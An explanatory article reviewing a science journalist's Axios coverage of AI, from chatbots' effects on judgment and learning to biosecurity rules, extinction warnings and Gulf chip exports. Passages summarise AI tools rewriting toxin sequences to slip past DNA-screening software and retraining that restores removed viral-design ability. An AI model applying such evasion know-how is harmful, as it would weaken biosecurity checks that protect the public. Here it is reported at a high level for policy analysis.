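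The London story also reported that Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University objected to crediting AI in statements such as "AI discovered new protein structures", because people designed the algorithms, chose the data and interpreted the output. Newman-Griffis thought such language gives away human agency and makes AI seem impossible to control. The objection is fair in the case of AlphaFold, which learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

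The argument is weaker for systems that choose their own experiments. Human discoverers also depend on other people's instruments, data and training, and they still get credit. A better reason for naming people is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. If researchers publish a claim that "AI" made 40 new materials and the materials turn out not to be new, those researchers have to correct it.

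### Chatbots and human judgment

In the lead story of the same March 2023 edition, Snyder asked how chatbots would affect the people who use them. ChatGPT had been out for less than four months and there was hardly any research on the subject, so she mostly collected questions from psychologists, under the headings of creativity, influence and trust.

Tara Behrend of Purdue University predicted that AI would "produce cliches" and that originality might become the new measure of productivity at work. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School tested a similar idea by reanalyzing experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with all of the ideas from the group without it. Nine people separately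 named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". This supports Behrend's prediction at the level of the group, but raters in the original experiments had found the ChatGPT ideas more creative when judging them one at a time, so an individual user would have had little reason to notice the repetition.

Gaurav Suri of San Francisco State University brought up a 1930s experiment on influence by the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people how far it moved. People tested alone each settled on their own range of answers. When they were tested in groups, their answers converged, and those later tested alone kept to the group's range. Suri wanted to know what would happen if one member of the group were a machine.

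Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London gave a partial answer in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. The first group chose "sad" 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then went from choosing "sad" about 50% of the time to 56%. They changed their minds about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, compared with about 11% in a group whose partners were people.

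The algorithm pulled people away from the correct answers about the faces, whereas following the group in Sherif's experiment did no harm because the light never moved and there was no correct answer. However, the algorithm was an image classifier. A chatbot that gives reasons for its answers might be more persuasive, or it might give people more to object to.

On trust, Snyder reported two findings that seem to conflict. Most people say they would rather have a human make a decision than an algorithm, but Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University had found that they rely more on an algorithm's advice when making specific predictions. Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published the main study in 2019. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but half were told that it came from an algorithm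 and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. At those averages, someone who guessed 150 pounds and then received advice of 170 would move to 159 if the advice came from an algorithm and 156 if it came from people.

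The effect shrank when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts in national security gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. The tasks also had numerical answers, whereas Chiara Longoni of Boston University, who told Snyder about people's "general distrust" of machines, had studied patients' reluctance to accept medical advice from AI.

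Snyder's newsletter said people "prefer" algorithmic advice and cited only an unpublished paper. The web version, Axios' *How AI might change our judgment and decision-making* (2023), now says people "use" it more, and an editor's note adds the 2019 study. The new verb is more accurate because the experiment measured how far people moved their guesses, not which adviser they liked. It also removes most of the conflict with Longoni, since people can dislike a source of advice and still follow it.

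Relying on an algorithm is sensible when it is right, so users need some way to tell when it isn't. Snyder's newsletter of 20 June 2024 led with an attempt to provide one. Axios described a new algorithm for catching confident but wrong answers, and warned that such errors are especially risky when people rely too much on chatbots for medical or legal information. The method, from Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. It then computes

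H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If all ten differ, H is 2.3, and the user should be suspicious. The method catches answers the model is making up on the spot. It misses a false belief that the model repeats every time.

Snyder also left open whether chatbots would affect critical thinking. Noble cites a 2025 study in which Michael Gerlich found a strong negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking. But Gerlich surveyed people only once, and the correlation may exist because weaker critical thinkers use AI more.

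An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, also published in 2025, is better evidence about skills. They gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with math practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. It improved practice scores even more, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

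## What did she report about AI's dangers and the rules proposed for it?

Relying too much on a chatbot mostly harms the user, but Snyder also reported on wider dangers, from engineered viruses to advanced chips that might end up in China. Her fullest piece on rules for AI is "A call for AI biosecurity rules," the second item in her newsletter of 22 August 2024 (Axios, 2024). The item is unsigned, but it is almost certainly hers because it ran in her newsletter and uses the phrase "told me" when citing one of the experts.

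### The biosecurity proposal

Biosecurity means preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms or toxins. Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, who run the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had published a proposal with several co-authors in the journal Science that day. They said AI developers' promises to test their own models are "important but cannot stand alone", and wanted two kinds of law.

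One proposal would require developers to have certain models evaluated before release. It covered two groups of models that learn from biological data such as DNA and protein sequences: those trained with large amounts of computing power on large amounts of biological data, and those trained on sensitive biological data, even if the models were much smaller. The rules were meant to cover private companies as well as federally funded researchers, since companies do much of this work, and to spare most academic models.

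Snyder didn't say how much computing power would count as large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI offers a guide, because it required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. Training it therefore took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 times the limit. HyenaDNA, the Stanford model in the newsletter's earlier story on biology, has a few million parameters and falls far below the limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

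The other law would make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. A dangerous sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and most laboratories buy their DNA from a supplier. Software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier investigates any match. The check is the same whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

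Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University disagreed with the push for regulation. At a think tank event the day before, she said that producing biological weapons is "very complex, very complicated", despite a widespread impression that AI makes it easy. She wanted researchers to understand what biological models can do, and then assess the risks, before governments regulated the models.

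In response, Cicero argued at the same event for looking ahead and listening to what AI developers expect of their next models. The two positions are closer than Snyder's "Friction point" label suggests. A mandatory test before release is a way to find out what a model can do, which Ouagrham-Gormley wanted to know. She and Cicero differ on whether the government should require the test before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Her objection is also a weak argument against DNA screening, which would be useful even if AI added nothing to the risk.

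Snyder gave the proposal more space than the objection. She quoted Cicero and the Science paper at length and ended with Inglesby, who said it was "incumbent on" leading countries to set up their own systems of governance. Ouagrham-Gormley was the only critic she named.

### The evidence in 2024

Snyder gave the critics' side some evidence. She cited studies by OpenAI, RAND and other groups as evidence that the language models of the time "don't increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, but this overstates their findings.

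In OpenAI's study, from January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out a real effect. If scores typically varied by 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 25 experts would be

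2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57

A gain would then have to exceed about 1.1 points to count as significant, so a real improvement of 0.88 would usually go undetected.

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Both studies tested chatbots as advisers to people making plans, not the specialized biological models that the Science paper proposed regulating. The evidence in Snyder's item therefore didn't bear directly on that proposal.

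### What has happened since

The best experiment so far supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the laboratory work is hard. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt real laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

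The trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested models from mid-2025 with untrained people, so it is weak evidence about what a skilled biologist could do with a current model.

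The developers Cicero wanted to listen to have become more worried. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The companies set these thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models have reached them, an arrangement that the Science paper said was not enough on its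 own.

Specialized models have advanced too. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. James Black and colleagues then showed that further training on human viruses could restore some of the missing ability. This is a problem for any rule that relies on testing before release, because anyone who downloads a model can change it afterward.

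This makes screening DNA orders more important, but policy on it has gone backwards. Snyder reported that, from October 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The government postponed the requirement to April 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, and the office missed that deadline.

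In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that some of the screening software missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences most likely to work. The 3% it still missed are a reason to check customers as well as sequences, as the Science authors had proposed.

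### The farewell list and extinction

Two weeks after the biosecurity item, in the final edition of her newsletter, Snyder listed subjects she planned to watch. They included debates over "what guardrails might be needed" for AI and genome editing, which could help to develop medicines and vaccines but also bioweapons (Axios, 2024). The only other AI danger on the list, in the entry that mentions "massive gaps" in AI's abilities, is that people might trust AI systems with important decisions without knowing how to judge whether the systems deserve that trust. Interpretability research is partly an attempt to solve that problem.

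The list doesn't mention human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement about that risk in May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

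No article about the dispute that followed is confirmed as Snyder's, though so many archived Axios pages lack bylines that she may well have written one. The omission from the farewell list is also weak evidence of what she thought, because the list covers all of science in nine short entries and leaves out many other things a science journalist might worry about.

The subject later became much harder for news outlets to ignore. Axios' unbylined September 2026 article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the alarm after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

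### Chips for the Gulf

The farewell list also mentions Saudi Arabia's investments in AI and the United Arab Emirates' scientific collaborations. Eight months later, Snyder reported on both countries when President Trump toured the Gulf and announced a series of AI deals.

Her author page lists no co-authors for her two stories about the deals (Axios, 2026), but CSET's brief *U.S. AI Statecraft* credits the second, "Trump's Gulf gamble", to Snyder and her colleague Dave Lawler. The first may also have had co-authors.

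Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (16 May 2025) describes the terms of the deals. Nvidia would send 18,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia for a 500-megawatt data center built by Humain, a new company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The chipmaker AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone". In Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the United States planned a group of data centers that would eventually use 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt center. The Trump administration was reportedly considering letting the UAE have more than a million advanced chips.

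The first Saudi shipment, of 18,000 chips, would use only a small share of the power planned for its building. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes a later Humain project that would use up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first shipment would need about 56 megawatts, a ninth of the planned 500. The million chips reported for the UAE would need 3.1 gigawatts, so that figure made sense only for the full Abu Dhabi complex.

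The administration argued that American companies could win business abroad without letting the technology reach adversaries. A spokesman for the National Security Council told Axios that the two goals were "not mutually exclusive". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted fewer restrictions on chips. CSET adds that the deals could tie the Gulf's computing to American suppliers instead of Chinese ones and give Washington some influence over how other countries govern AI.

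Critics' immediate fear was that China would get access to the chips through the Gulf, since the UAE had close economic ties and some military ties with Beijing. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, expected the Gulf states to keep "hedging their bets". Critics' longer-term fear was that subsidies would lead American companies to build their data centers in the Gulf instead of at home. Goodrich thought American companies would still be the main users of the chips, but asked how much control they would have over machines "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert".

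The story gives Goodrich far more space than anyone who defended the deals, and it includes no Gulf or Chinese official. It also includes an unattributed judgment that the "business camp" was ahead and "forging ahead with deals before clear policy guidelines are in place". The shorter version in that day's Axios AI+ omits that judgment and only briefly mentions the fear about data centers moving abroad, without Goodrich's comments on it (Axios, 2025).

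Some evidence supported Goodrich's point about hedging. G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi, gave up its investments in Chinese companies in 2024, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reported that those holdings went to a fund under the UAE's national security adviser, who also oversaw G42.

The story's "Yes, but" section says that nobody had explained who would be allowed to use the chips or for what. This matters because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip over the internet instead of smuggling one.

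The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced that week, would deal with smuggling. It would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × reply time) / 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in China. But a chip that a Chinese company is renting in Abu Dhabi would pass the same test.

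The exports began more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each for G42 and Humain, so G42, the UAE company, could receive less than 4% of the million under discussion. In July 2026 the United States loosened controls considerably, letting the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, receive advanced chips without a license, Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return. Freifeld pointed to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran.

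In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Congress still hadn't passed the Chip Security Act, which supporters were trying to attach to the annual defense bill.

The Commerce Department issued a rule on rented chips that same month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. To comply, exporters must find out who a data center's customers are and who owns those customers, which is harder to check than a chip's location.
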